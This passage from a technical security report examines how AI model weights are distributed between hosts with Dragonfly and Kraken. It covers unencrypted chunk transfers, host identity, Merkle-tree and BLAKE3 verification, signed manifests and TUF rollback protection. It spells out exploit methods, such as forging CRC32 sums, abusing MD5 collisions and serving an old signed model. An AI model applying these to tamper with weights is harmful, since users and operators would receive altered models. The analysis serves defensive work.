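Even then, TLS may not have protected the chunks. Trail of Bits pointed to a comment in the chunk-downloading code indicating that TLS was permanently disabled there. In another reference configuration for the old daemon, Dragonfly set "insecure: true" for both the service that sent peers information about chunks and the one that uploaded them.

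### What current versions of Dragonfly protect

The manager no longer seems to issue certificates. Dragonfly's *Manager*, the reference configuration for version 2.5.0, has no settings for doing so. It has settings for certificate files that the operator supplies, but they are commented out, so TLS is off by default for the manager's connections to peers and schedulers. TLS is also off by default for the daemon, whose default manager address begins with "http://".

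On Kubernetes, a separate program called cert-manager can supply the files. According to Dragonfly's *Security*, cert-manager creates an issuer certificate and a server certificate, and renews both after two-thirds of their lifetime. The daemon, manager and scheduler then load these files from a Kubernetes Secret, a store for passwords and keys.

This arrangement should fix the vulnerability described in CVE-2025-59353, because peers no longer request certificates from the manager. But the documentation describes one server certificate, not one for each host. If an operator gives every daemon the same certificate and private key, a successful handshake shows that the peer belongs to the installation but doesn't identify the host. An attacker who copies the key from one of 2,000 hosts can then pose as any of them, and revoking the certificate cuts off all 2,000. To tell hosts apart, the operator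 has to create a separate certificate for each one.

A larger gap opened in January 2026, when Dragonfly 2.4.0 introduced the Vortex protocol for transfers between peers (Dragonfly, 2026). Vortex replaces gRPC, a general system for requests between programs, which earlier versions of Dragonfly's new daemon used to send chunks. Dragonfly's mutual TLS settings apply to gRPC. In June, version 2.5.0 removed the unused gRPC code for downloading chunks, according to CNCF.

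A Vortex request consists of a six-byte header, a task ID and a chunk number. In the protocol's specification, Dragonfly mentions encryption only as a possible future use for reserved message types. Vortex messages travel over plain TCP by default, so the weights appear to cross the network unencrypted even if an operator has turned on mutual TLS everywhere Dragonfly offers it. A company that had encrypted its chunks under an earlier version may have lost that protection in a routine upgrade without changing any settings.

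Dragonfly's 2.5.0 configuration assigns port 4000 to the gRPC service and port 4005 to chunk transfers over TCP. Even if port 4000 requires a certificate, an attacker who knows the task ID can request the chunks directly from port 4005.

Operators can choose QUIC instead of TCP. QUIC always encrypts its traffic with TLS 1.3, so it should hide the chunks from someone who only listens. But operators can't configure a certificate issuer for the QUIC port. Unless the daemon has some other way to check certificates, it can't tell a real peer from an attacker who intercepts the connection. For now, an operator who needs both encryption and authentication could run Dragonfly inside an encrypted tunnel between hosts, such as WireGuard or IPsec.

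Administrators' logins have a similar weakness. The manager signs login tokens with a secret key, and the reference configuration includes a default one, the word "dragonfly" in encoded form. Dragonfly instructs operators to change it in production. If they forget, anyone who has read the public documentation should be able to forge a token.

### The cost of encrypting the chunks

Dragonfly's own speed tests give a rough idea of how much encryption slows downloads. Compared with gRPC, Vortex cut the download time for a large file by 50% over unencrypted TCP and by 40% over encrypted QUIC. A download that took 100 seconds over gRPC would take 50 seconds over TCP and 60 over QUIC, or 20% longer with encryption. For a 140 GB model on a 100-gigabit link, that would add about two seconds to the 11 seconds the transfer takes at full speed.

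QUIC differs from TCP in other ways, including how it recovers lost data, so encryption probably explains only part of the gap. Dragonfly's announcement doesn't list the hardware or link speed, and the result could differ on a very fast network.

A rough calculation also suggests that hosts can spare the processor time for encryption. Server processors have special instructions for AES, the usual cipher, and one core can encrypt about 3 GB a second. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 GB a second, so filling it takes about four cores, and decrypting data that arrives at the same speed takes about four more. A large GPU host often has more than 100 cores and would need these eight for less than a minute. At the speed limits in Kraken's sample settings, encryption would occupy about a sixth of one core.

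The handshakes add even less overhead, because a peer with ten connections performs only ten handshakes for the whole model. Performance was a better reason for Uber's engineers to leave out TLS when moving ordinary software than it is for a company moving secret weights.

### What an attacker has to steal

The strength of an identity depends on what an attacker needs to copy it and how long the copy works on another machine.

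| Proof of identity | What the attacker needs | How long it works on another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Control of the address or of its traffic; no secret | As long as that control lasts |
| Long-lived host certificate | The private key file on the host's disk | Until expiry or revocation, often months |
| Short-lived workload identity | The private key in the program's memory | Typically up to an hour |
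| Hardware attestation | A key inside a chip that doesn't release it | Not at all, unless the attacker extracts the key or relays requests to the host |

A network address is weak evidence of a peer's identity because the network may later assign it to another machine. Some cloud networks block machines from using each other's addresses, which makes an address stronger evidence, but the peer checking it then relies on the cloud provider's settings.

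To use a long-lived certificate, a peer must hold its private key, which is stored in a file. That file may end up in a backup or a copy of the host's disk, and a flaw like the one that let Dragonfly's peers read each other's files would expose it to the whole network.

SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, and SPIRE, software that implements it, aim to get rid of such files. A company could give the peer daemon for one model a name like spiffe://company.example/model-a/peer. SPIRE then works in two stages:

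1. SPIRE's agent on host 17 proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider or by a security chip.
2. The peer daemon contacts the agent on the same host and presents no password. The agent asks the operating system which program is calling and which user or container it runs under. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the daemon receives a certificate and a private key.

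The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the agent replaces it well before it expires. Since the name belongs to a program and not a machine, a compromised monitoring tool on host 17 can't obtain the peer daemon's certificate unless it also takes over the operating system or the agent. The name can also include the model, which lets peers check permission simply. However, an attacker who controls the central server can issue a certificate for any name, which makes that server an attractive target.

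Hardware attestation adds evidence about the software on the host. As the host starts, each program hashes the next one and records the digest in a security chip before running it. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded digests, using a key that is supposed to stay inside the chip. The verifier then compares the digests with those of approved software. An issuer can require the host to pass this check before signing its certificate.

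An attacker might relay the verifier's request to a genuine host and present the host's reply as their own. To prevent this, the signed statement has to include the host's TLS public key, and the matching private key has to stay on the host. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some processors, but attestation is still much harder to defeat than a credential stored in a file on disk.

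### When the attacker is on a genuine host

None of these methods stops an attacker who has taken over host 17. The attacker's connections come from the host's real address, with a valid certificate and handshakes signed by the real key. Even if a chip holds the key, the attacker can use the chip to sign while still on the host. SPIRE's agent keeps renewing the certificate as long as the program that requests it looks like the registered one.

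Attestation may reveal an altered program the next time the host starts, but it often misses attacks on approved software. Trail of Bits found that Dragonfly's official daemon let other peers write files to its host. The daemon's digest would have matched the approved list before and after an attacker used the flaw.

Stronger identities help once the company discovers the break-in and shuts the attacker out of host 17. A stolen long-lived key may still work from another machine for months, but a one-hour certificate expires within the hour, and a key inside a chip never left the host. If each host has its own certificate, the company can revoke host 17's and leave the other 1,999 hosts running. It can also search the other hosts' logs for host 17's name to find out which other models the attacker downloaded.

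## How a peer checks each chunk

A compromised host with a valid certificate can still send altered weights, so the receiving host has to check each chunk before passing it on.

Suppose a swarm has 200 hosts, and in each round every host that has a given chunk sends it to one more host. If a hostile host gets the chunk from the seed in the first round and alters it, about half of all later copies derive from the altered one. After eight rounds, about 100 hosts have the wrong data, although the hostile host sent it only seven times. Most of the affected hosts received it from honest neighbours that hadn't checked it, so they would identify the wrong machines as the source.

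*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification v2* (Cohen, 2008) requires peers to check a chunk before they announce it, so an altered chunk goes no further than the first honest host. That host can conclude that the sender is hostile or faulty. An honest peer can still send bad data if its disk damages a chunk after the check. The bao_tree library has an optional serving mode that checks each chunk again just before sending it.

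With an ordinary hash of the whole file, a host can't verify anything until the entire file has arrived, as *BLAKE3* (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) points out. By then the host may have passed on every chunk. To find out which peer sent bad data, it would have to download the file again from other peers and compare the two copies. Tvix's *BlobStore*, the documentation for part of a package manager, adds that checking early lets the host end the connection as soon as a peer sends wrong data.

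### What the hash function has to withstand

Digest checks depend on two properties of the hash function:

- Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who is given one input can find a different input with the same digest. It stops a hostile peer from making a false chunk that matches an honestly published digest.
- Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two different inputs with the same digest. It stops an attacker who can influence the original file. Without it, such an attacker could prepare two versions of a chunk with one digest, let the publisher test and sign the harmless version, and later have a hostile peer send the other.

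Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because the attacker can choose both inputs. For a good hash function with an n-bit digest, finding a second preimage takes about 2^n attempts and finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2), or 2^256 and 2^128 for SHA-256. At a trillion trillion attempts a second, 2^128 attempts would take about 11 million years. BLAKE3, a newer hash function, also produces 256-bit digests, but its designers aim for a strength of 2^128 against both attacks.

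Model weights suit a collision attack rather well, because attackers usually build collisions from stretches of random-looking bytes, which would stand out in a text document but not among billions of numbers. Older hash functions no longer resist these attacks. According to *BitTorrent v2*, a post by the developers of the BitTorrent library libtorrent, work on version 2 of the protocol began shortly after Google announced a collision in SHA-1, which version 1 used. MD5, which Dragonfly has relied on, also lacks collision resistance. Kraken's 32-bit sums don't prevent an attacker from finding a collision or from making a chunk that matches the sum of an existing one.

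### A flat list of digests

The simplest manifest for checking chunks is a list with one digest for each. For a 140 GB model in chunks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes):

- Number of chunks: 140,000,000,000 / 4,194,304 = 33,378.6, so 33,379 chunks, the last one shorter than the rest.
- Size of the list: 33,379 × 32 bytes = 1,068,128 bytes, or about 1.07 MB.

A host has to trust this list, but it doesn't have to get all 1.07 MB from a trusted machine. The publisher can hash the list and use the 32-byte hash as the model's identifier. A host that has the right identifier can then fetch the list from any peer, check that its hash matches the identifier, and use it to check chunks.

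Flat lists have two drawbacks. First, the list grows as the chunks shrink. Libtorrent's developers explain that publishers of large files use larger chunks to keep the list short, so a host has to download more data again after a failed check. Second, as Tvix describes, a file's identifier depends on the chunk size. If one team splits a model into 4 MiB chunks and another splits it into 64 MiB chunks, the two lists have different digests, and the hosts can't tell that the files are identical.

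### A Merkle tree

A Merkle tree replaces the list with a single digest, called the root, and lets a host check any chunk against it. The publisher hashes the chunks, then hashes the digests in pairs until only one is left. For four chunks, with H as the hash function and ‖ meaning that two digests are joined end to end:

- d1 = H(chunk 1), d2 = H(chunk 2), d3 = H(chunk 3), d4 = H(chunk 4)
- d12 = H(d1 ‖ d2), d34 = H(d3 ‖ d4)
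- root = H(d12 ‖ d34)

In the earlier example with hosts A to D, C received chunk 3 from D. Suppose C has only the root. D sends two digests along with the chunk, d4 and d12, and C checks them as follows:

1. C hashes the chunk it received to get d3.
2. C joins d3 to d4 and hashes the result to get d34.
3. C joins d12 to d34, hashes the result and compares it with the root.

The two digests that D supplied, d4 and d12, form a Merkle proof. C doesn't have to trust them. If D altered chunk 3, C would calculate a different d3, and D would have to find a false d4 or d12 that still led to the right root, which would require breaking the hash function.

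A proof contains one digest for each level of the tree. Since 33,379 lies between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536), the tree for the 140 GB model has 16 levels above the chunks, and a proof has 16 digests, or 512 bytes. The sizes change with the chunk size:

| Chunk size | Chunks in 140 GB | Flat list | Proof for one chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 KiB | 8,544,922 | 273 MB | 768 bytes |
| 1 MiB | 133,515 | 4.27 MB | 576 bytes |
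| 4 MiB | 33,379 | 1.07 MB | 512 bytes |
| 64 MiB | 2,087 | 67 KB | 384 bytes |

For chunks of 4 MiB or more, a server fleet gains little from a hash tree. The complete list of hashes crosses a 100-gigabit link in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and sending a separate proof with every chunk would take 17 MB in total, 16 times the size of the list. Trees are more useful when the chunks are small, when a host needs only part of a file, or when different systems split the same file differently.

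### BitTorrent v2

BitTorrent version 2 (BEP 52) builds a separate SHA-256 tree for every file. The bottom level is always made of 16 KiB blocks, whatever the chunk size. Identical files therefore always have the same root, which avoids giving one model several identifiers.

Peers still announce whole chunks. The metadata file contains the tree's digests at the level where each one covers one chunk. A 4 MiB chunk has 256 blocks, so this is the eighth level above the blocks, and the digests for the 140 GB model again take up 1.07 MB. Cohen requires peers to check that these digests hash to the file's root, and to treat the metadata as invalid if they don't.

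If a chunk fails its check, the host can find the bad block without downloading the whole chunk again:

1. The host requests the digests of the chunk's 256 blocks from a peer, which takes 8,192 bytes.
2. It combines them pair by pair and confirms that they lead to the chunk's digest.
3. It hashes the blocks it already has and finds the one that doesn't match.
4. It downloads that 16 KiB block from another peer.

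The host also learns which peer sent a bad block. In version 1, the blocks of one chunk could come from several peers, and when a chunk failed, the host couldn't tell which of them had sent the bad block, so programs guessed using rules of thumb. With a digest for each block, libtorrent's developers write, a host can identify the sender "with certainty". This identifies the connection, but if the peers don't authenticate each other, the host can block an address without being able to prove which machine was using it.

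BitTorrent identifies a download by the SHA-256 digest of a section of the metadata that includes the file roots. Trackers and the opening messages between peers use only the first 20 of the digest's 32 bytes, because the older protocol had no room for more. Finding a collision takes about 2^80 attempts with 20 bytes and 2^128 with all 32, so an operator should give hosts the full digest and have them check the metadata against all of it.

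### BLAKE3 verified streaming

Every BLAKE3 digest is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are 1 KiB blocks, so a publisher can compute an ordinary BLAKE3 digest of a weight file without choosing a chunk size, and peers can agree on one later.

O’Connor and colleagues describe how a host checks a file while it is still arriving. The sender transmits each pair of digests before the data below it. For the four-chunk example:

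1. The host receives d12 and d34, hashes them together and compares the result with the digest of the whole file.
2. It receives d1 and d2 and checks that they hash to d12.
3. It receives chunk 1, checks it against d1, and can use it immediately.
4. It receives chunk 2 and checks it against d2, which it has kept from step 2.
5. It receives d3 and d4, checks them against d34, and then does the same for chunks 3 and 4.

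The host receives each pair of digests only once. Sending the complete tree, down to the 1 KiB blocks, adds 6.25% to the download, or 8.75 GB for a 140 GB model. That is too much, but peers can leave out the lower levels and check larger chunks, as Tvix's documentation explains. With 4 MiB chunks, the remaining 33,378 pairs take up 2.14 MB. The Bao tool can also store the tree in a separate file, so the weight file stays in the format the model server expects. If a host needs only some of the weights, for instance because several hosts split one copy of the model between them, Bao can send the requested byte range with only the digests needed to check it.

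Tree hashes can have flaws that a flat list doesn't. If the hash function treats chunks and pairs of digests the same way, an attacker could present the 64 bytes of d1 and d2 as one chunk and the 64 bytes of d3 and d4 as another. This 128-byte file would have the same root as the real model. BLAKE3 prevents this by marking chunks and pairs differently before hashing them. BitTorrent v2 records each file's length next to its root, so a host would notice that the false file was far too short.

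A hostile peer can also lie about the file's length. Bao's specification forbids a program to rely on the stated length until it has checked the last chunk. If a peer claims that the file is empty and the program stops without checking anything, the program accepts an empty file under any digest. Bao's developer admits making such mistakes in early versions. An operator should therefore test the daemon with false lengths and damaged proofs as well as altered chunks, because a correct hash function doesn't prevent these mistakes.

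### How long the checks take

Hashing speed depends on the processor. Many recent server processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which make it about four times as fast. In tests by O'Connor and colleagues on an Intel server processor without these instructions, BLAKE3 reached 12 times the speed of SHA-256 on a single core. The following are rough figures for one core:

| Hash function | Speed | Time for 140 GB | Cores needed to keep up with a 100-gigabit link |
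|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 without special instructions | 0.5 GB/s | 4 min 40 s | 25 |
| SHA-256 with special instructions | 2 GB/s | 70 s | 7 |
| BLAKE3 | 6 GB/s | 23 s | 3 |

A host can check different chunks on different cores, so seven cores are enough to check SHA-256 digests as fast as the weights arrive. Encryption might need another eight cores, so the two together would occupy 15 cores for well under a minute.

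A single SHA-256 digest of the whole file can't be computed on several cores at once, because each step needs the result of the one before. The host could receive 140 GB in 11 seconds and then spend 70 seconds checking it on one core. Splitting the model into 15 files and checking them in parallel cuts this to about 5 seconds. BLAKE3 can spread the work for one file over many cores. In the same tests, its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 16, after which the server's memory became the limit.

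Checking each chunk before forwarding it also adds a short delay at every host. At 2 GB a second, a 4 MiB chunk takes about 2 milliseconds to check, so eight hosts in a row add 17 milliseconds. A 1 GiB chunk, the largest that Dragonfly's transfer protocol supports, takes about half a second to check, so eight hosts add more than 4 seconds. These delays are small compared with the harm from spreading bad data, and a company can reduce them by using smaller chunks.

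### Where the digests come from

All of these checks are useless if an attacker can replace the digests along with the data. What an attacker can replace depends on where along the path from publisher to peer the attacker is:

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can replace | With a signature that the host checks |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's build system | The weights, before anyone computes their digests | No protection; the publisher signs the altered model |
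| Signing key | The manifest, with a valid signature | No protection, unless the host requires signatures from other keys too |
| Registry | The weights and the manifest together | The host rejects a false manifest, but may accept an old one |
| Coordinator | Any digests it passes on, and the list of peers | The host rejects false digests; the attacker can still cause delays |
| Sending peer | The chunks it sends | The digests already catch this |
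| Receiving host | The public key or the checking program | No protection on that host |

Without a signature, the registry is the most valuable target for an attacker who wants to replace a model. The attacker can change the manifest and weight files there and affect every host that downloads the model, and all the chunk checks will still pass. The coordinator is nearly as valuable a target if it also supplies digests.

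In their assessment of Dragonfly, Moore and colleagues criticised the project for relying on TLS alone to protect digests as they travelled between components. These digests determine which content a peer retrieves. TLS shows that a digest came unchanged from the machine at the other end of the connection, but not where that machine got it. If a digest passes through three services, each one decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next, and any of them could change it.

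The reviewers were also concerned that if a peer ends up with a false digest, investigators can't tell which component introduced it. They suggested that Dragonfly's manager sign the digests. That would expose changes made by a scheduler or a peer, but an attacker who took over the manager could sign false digests too. A signature made by the model's publisher, with a key that no machine in the distribution system holds, covers this case as well. The problem is more serious because TLS is off by default in Dragonfly's current configuration, so many installations may not protect the digests in transit either.

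### Signed manifests for models

Publishers of models had no common format for such signatures until June 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The signing program hashes every file in the model, including the settings and any code, and lists the digests in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and stores it with the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that each manifest entry includes the file's path as well as its digest, which prevents an attacker from swapping two properly signed files within a model.

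A host should still be careful with paths it receives from a manifest. Cohen warns that a path containing ".." can lead a program to write outside the intended folder, which would give an attacker much the same power as the flaw that let Dragonfly's peers write files to each other's disks. The host should verify the signature before acting on anything in the manifest.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key, a certificate from the company's own issuer, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal. To verify a model, a host specifies which identity it expects and which provider should have confirmed it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Sigstore's public service also records signatures in a public log, which helps expose misuse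 of an identity. For companies that don't want outsiders to learn when they sign an unreleased model, the OpenSSF format also supports private Sigstore installations.

The format that Maruseac and colleagues describe has one digest per file, like the registry manifest that Qi and colleagues print, so peers can't use it to check single chunks. In some systems the first seed might calculate the chunk digests from whatever it downloads, but then a compromised seed can supply false ones, and the other hosts won't notice until they check the complete file. A publisher could avoid this by adding the 1.07 MB list of chunk digests to the model as another file before signing, so that the signature covers every chunk. Signing a BLAKE3 digest for each file would also cover every chunk, without a list.

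The host also needs to get the right public key, or the right expected identity, from somewhere other than the registry and the coordinator. Otherwise an attacker who controls the source of the key can replace it together with the manifest. Companies can build the key into the disk image they use to set up their hosts. The host also has to refuse unsigned models, or an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the signature.

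### Old models with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after the publisher replaces the model. Suppose version 11 of a model gives dangerous answers to certain prompts, and the company releases version 12 to fix this. An attacker who controls the registry can answer every request for the latest version with the manifest of version 11. The company did sign that manifest, so the signature is valid, every chunk matches, and the peer accepts the model without the fix. The parts of the OpenSSF format that Maruseac and colleagues describe include no expiry date or version number that would reveal this.

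The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates whose development began in 2009, covers three attacks of this kind:

- In a rollback attack, a host that has already seen version 12 receives version 11. The host remembers the highest version number it has seen and refuses anything lower.
- In a freeze attack, a host that has version 11 never learns about version 12. The host requires a recent signed statement of what the latest version is, and notices when it stops getting new ones.
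- In a mix-and-match attack, a host receives files that were never current at the same time, such as new weights with an old safety filter. A signed list records which versions belong together.

TUF divides the signing among four roles so that one stolen key does less damage. The "targets" role signs the digests and sizes of the files. The "snapshot" role signs the list of current versions. The "timestamp" role regularly signs a short statement containing the digest of that list, and the "root" role signs the list of keys that the other three may use. Only the timestamp key has to be on a machine that signs automatically. Someone who steals only that key can keep hosts on an old version but can't make them accept a new, false model. A company can also require several signatures for one role, such as three out of five, and keep the root keys offline.

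Newly installed hosts depend most on the timestamp because they have no record of earlier versions, which matters in a fleet that often rebuilds its hosts. If each statement is valid for one day, a freeze attack can go unnoticed for at most a day, but a signing service outage longer than a day also looks like an attack. Under TUF, the operator decides how to respond, and might let existing hosts continue with the model they have while stopping new ones from loading it.

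Operators sometimes need to go back to an old version, for example when version 12 turns out to be worse than version 11. Hosts that enforce TUF's rules would refuse version 11, so the company has to sign the old weights again under a higher number, such as version 13. Signing them again also leaves a record of who decided to bring them back.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls timestamps by far the most controversial part of TUF because they address a fairly narrow threat. A company that deploys its own models can use a simpler method and have its deployment system give each host the exact digest of the model it should run. A host that asks for a specific digest can't receive an old model in its place. The company then has to protect the deployment system as carefully as a signing key, since anyone who controls it can choose an old digest. Hosts that request a label such as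 "latest" from a registry are at the greatest risk of receiving an old model, and they benefit most from TUF.

### The choice of signature algorithm

The signature algorithms came into question in December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In separate guidance, aimed mainly at classified and military systems, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods. It recommends the government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet.

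A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Operators therefore can't tell whether their own manifests are affected.

Changing the signature algorithm for model manifests is fairly easy. Each model needs at most a handful of signatures, and even a post-quantum signature of a few kilobytes is negligible next to a 140 GB model. Old signatures are also less of a worry than old encrypted traffic, which an attacker can record today and decrypt years later if the encryption fails. A forged signature is useful only while hosts still accept the key, so a company can protect its hosts by signing its current models with a new algorithm and removing the old key from every host.

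The chunk digests look safer than the signatures. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argued that language models won't break symmetric cryptography, which is usually taken to include hash functions. Aumasson helped design BLAKE3 and so has some stake in the conclusion. The evidence also came from AES, which is a cipher, not a hash function. Anthropic's model had improved an attack on a version of AES with 7 rounds of scrambling but found nothing against the full version with 10.

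### No protection against theft

None of these measures makes weights harder to steal. A digest check protects the host that receives a chunk, but it doesn't stop a thief from receiving one. TUF's specification explicitly excludes the confidentiality of an update's contents from its goals, since most software updates are public.

Integrity checks can also help a thief. Someone who collects 33,379 chunks from a dozen peers over several days can use the company's manifest, which lists a digest for every chunk, to check that the copy is complete and undamaged. If the manifest has a valid signature, the thief can also use it to prove to a buyer that the stolen weights are genuine.

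## How chunk checks failed in Dragonfly and Kraken

Dragonfly and Kraken check every chunk as it arrives, but both systems have had flaws that let altered chunks pass. The version of Dragonfly that Trail of Bits audited in 2023 relied on MD5, a hash function with known collisions. Kraken uses a checksum designed to detect accidental damage, and its agents don't check the finished file against the SHA-256 digest that names it. Kraken had no reported fix as of mid-November 2026.

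### SHA-256 over MD5

Trail of Bits found that Dragonfly's daemon checked a download in three steps:

1. It computed the MD5 digest of each arriving chunk and compared it with the digest it had received for that chunk.
2. When it had all the chunks, it joined their MD5 digests in order and computed the SHA-256 digest of the result.
3. It compared this final value with the one on record for the file, and rejected the file if they differed.

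Step 2 looks strong because nobody has found a collision in SHA-256. But its only input is the list of MD5 digests. Suppose an attacker has two different files, X and Y, each with two chunks. The first chunks of both files have the same MD5 digest, a, and the second chunks also share a digest, b:

- Final value for X: SHA-256(a ‖ b)
- Final value for Y: SHA-256(a ‖ b)

SHA-256 receives the same input both times, so it gives the same output. A stronger function would do the same. If Dragonfly had computed SHA-256 over the contents of the chunks, X and Y would have had different values.

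If two versions of a model differ in only one of 2,087 chunks, the attacker needs only one colliding pair, because the other digests already match. MD5's flaws let an ordinary computer find a simple collision in seconds, whereas a perfect 128-bit hash function would require about 2^64 attempts. The two chunks in a simple collision are nearly identical. With more computing, the attacker can take two chunks with very different contents and add a few hundred bytes of filler to each so that the digests match. In a weight file, the filler would replace a few hundred numbers.

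### Who could have used the collision

In the consultants' example, an attacker shares a harmless image with other peers, who test it and vouch for it. The attacker then sends another host the colliding chunks of a malicious image, and these pass every check.

The attacker has to create both files, because MD5 still resists second-preimage attacks in practice. A compromised peer therefore couldn't have used this flaw to alter weights that a company's own staff had produced. Only someone who makes or delivers the model could use it, such as an outside supplier, a publisher on a public hub or an insider on the training team. They could also deliver a harmful model directly, but the collision would let them show reviewers a clean model and send the harmful one only to selected hosts.

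Trail of Bits wasn't certain that Dragonfly's use of MD5 was exploitable. It wrote that MD5's remaining strength "may be enough" there, but rated the finding as high severity and medium difficulty. It asked the developers whether their checks needed to resist collisions or only preimage attacks. A fleet that runs models from outside suppliers needs collision resistance, because the operator can't know how a supplier produced the file.

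Other gaps weakened the checks further. The request format had a field for a digest of the complete file, but it was optional. Parts of the code also accepted several hash functions, including MD5. The consultants didn't establish whether an attacker could force a host to use MD5 when a better function was available, but they recommended removing the option. When a host imported a file along with a digest, the daemon didn't check the file against the digest, and a comment in the code marked that step as still to do.

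### Tiny files over plain HTTP

Dragonfly's scheduler fetched copies of very small files from peers so that it could give the contents directly to later hosts. In the audited code, it always requested these copies over HTTP, so they crossed the network unencrypted.

A network attacker with no certificate could intercept the request and answer it with a different file. The code that Trail of Bits quotes compares the data's length with the expected length, so the false file would have to be the same size. Trail of Bits warned that the weak integrity checks might not detect the change, and that peers might then use the malicious file.

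MD5's lack of collision resistance doesn't fully explain how this attack would work, because an attacker who didn't write the original file would again need a second preimage to match its MD5 digest. The attack requires either a file that the attacker prepared in advance or a path on which nothing checks the digest. Trail of Bits rated the attack's difficulty as high. Weights are much too large for this attack, but a model package may include a settings file that is short enough.

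Dragonfly's developers responded by making the protocol and TLS settings for these downloads configurable. Trail of Bits accepted this as a fix, although operators still have to make sure their installation uses HTTPS.

### What Dragonfly uses now

None of the changes that Dragonfly submitted for the fix review addressed the MD5 problem, which was assigned CVE-2025-59354 two years later. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59354* (2025) repeats the audit's description and example, so this is clearly the same finding. GitLab scores it 5.3 out of 10 (medium), assuming that an attacker could do only limited harm to integrity. That score is too low for a fleet where one altered file can change a model's output to users.

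GitLab, GitHub's *CVE-2025-59354* (2025) and the vulnerability database of Go (2025), the old daemon's programming language, all list 2.1.0 as the fixed version. This is probably wrong, as it was for the audit's other two late notices, because 2.1.0 came out before the fix review. The databases' agreement adds little evidence because GitLab and Go both refer to the GitHub notice, and Go marks its entry as unreviewed.

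Dragonfly's hash functions still included MD5 in version 2.3.0 in July 2025, according to the package documentation (pkg.go.dev, *digest*, 2025). This may be harmless, since some file stores publish MD5 digests and a program needs the function to read them. A function added in version 2.2.3 is more worrying. It computes a single CRC32 checksum from several strings, and it has the same form as the SHA-256 function that combined the chunk digests in the audited code. If Dragonfly now uses CRC32 for the same purpose, it has replaced a weak hash function with a checksum that offers no protection against deliberate changes.

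The documentation lists these functions without showing where Dragonfly uses them, and the current daemon is a separate program written in Rust. The documentation therefore doesn't establish which function protects chunks today, or whether the daemon compares the complete file with a SHA-256 digest. Until an operator has tested this, the safe assumption is that the chunk checks catch only accidental corruption. The operator can test this on a few isolated hosts by having one serve an altered chunk with an unchanged checksum. If the receiving host accepts the file, the operator has to add a check outside Dragonfly.

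### Kraken's 32-bit sums

In Uber's published source code, Kraken's manifest has four fields: the chunk length, a list of 32-bit chunk sums, the file length, and the file's name, which is its SHA-256 digest. Uber's package documentation from June 2026 confirms the size of the sums but doesn't name the algorithm. VulnCheck's *Kraken Agents Peer-to-Peer Download Cache Poisoning via Digest Verification Bypass* (2026), the official record of the flaw, identifies the algorithm as CRC32.

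Short sums save very little space. A 10 GB blob has 2,385 chunks of 4 MiB, so its list of sums takes up 9.5 KB. A list of SHA-256 digests would take up 76 KB.

CRC32 has a 1 in 2^32 chance of missing random damage, which is adequate for accidents even at Kraken's scale. Uber's engineers reported 23 petabytes a day, or about 5.75 billion chunks of 4 MB. Even if one chunk in a million arrived damaged, the check would miss a damaged chunk only about once every 2,000 years.

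A deliberate change can evade CRC32 because CRC32 is linear. The effect of changing bits in a chunk depends only on which bits changed, not on the rest of the chunk. An attacker can therefore calculate how an alteration shifts the sum, then change four more bytes to shift it back. Four bytes amount to two of the roughly 2.1 million 2-byte weights in a chunk. Unlike the MD5 attack, this works on a file that someone else made.

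Kraken also identifies each download by a SHA-1 digest of the manifest's fields. Like Dragonfly's outer SHA-256, this digest covers the chunk sums but not the chunks themselves, so an altered chunk with the same sum as the original leaves it unchanged.

### A cache that doesn't check the name

A SHA-256 check of the finished file would still have caught the alteration. An older copy of the agent code from the project that Wang and colleagues presented has no such step:

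1. The agent confirms that the arriving chunk has the expected length.
2. It writes the chunk into the download file and calculates the sum at the same time.
3. If the sum doesn't match the manifest, the agent treats the chunk as missing so that it can fetch it again.
4. If the sum matches, the agent marks the chunk as complete, and other hosts can now download it.
5. When all the chunks are complete, the agent moves the file into its cache under its SHA-256 name.

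Restarting the agent doesn't help, because if every chunk is already marked "complete", the agent moves the file into the cache without calculating anything.

Kraken's other components handle digests more carefully, but they often rely on other code for the check. Uber's documentation for Kraken's storage code requires the name of a file created in the upload-side cache to match the file's hash. When a program moves an upload into the cache, Uber expects that program to have checked the contents. The upload side also has a setting to skip hash verification, and the release notes from Uber (2025) include a new option to disable verification. The agents' download store has settings for folders, clean-up and the size of reads and writes, but none for hash checks.

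Speed seems to be the reason. The manifest code relies on the caller to supply the right digest because, according to a comment, "re-computing it is expensive". Computing the digest of a 10 GB blob takes about 5 seconds on one core with SHA-256 instructions, or 20 seconds without them. Downloading the blob at 300 MB a second takes 33 seconds, so the check would add a noticeable delay, but a small one compared with the time a company spends preparing a new model.

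### CVE-2026-75625

The flaw became public on June 21, 2026, and VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers, published the official record on August 18. Its advisory credits a researcher called geo-chen and lists every version of Kraken up to 0.1.27 as affected.

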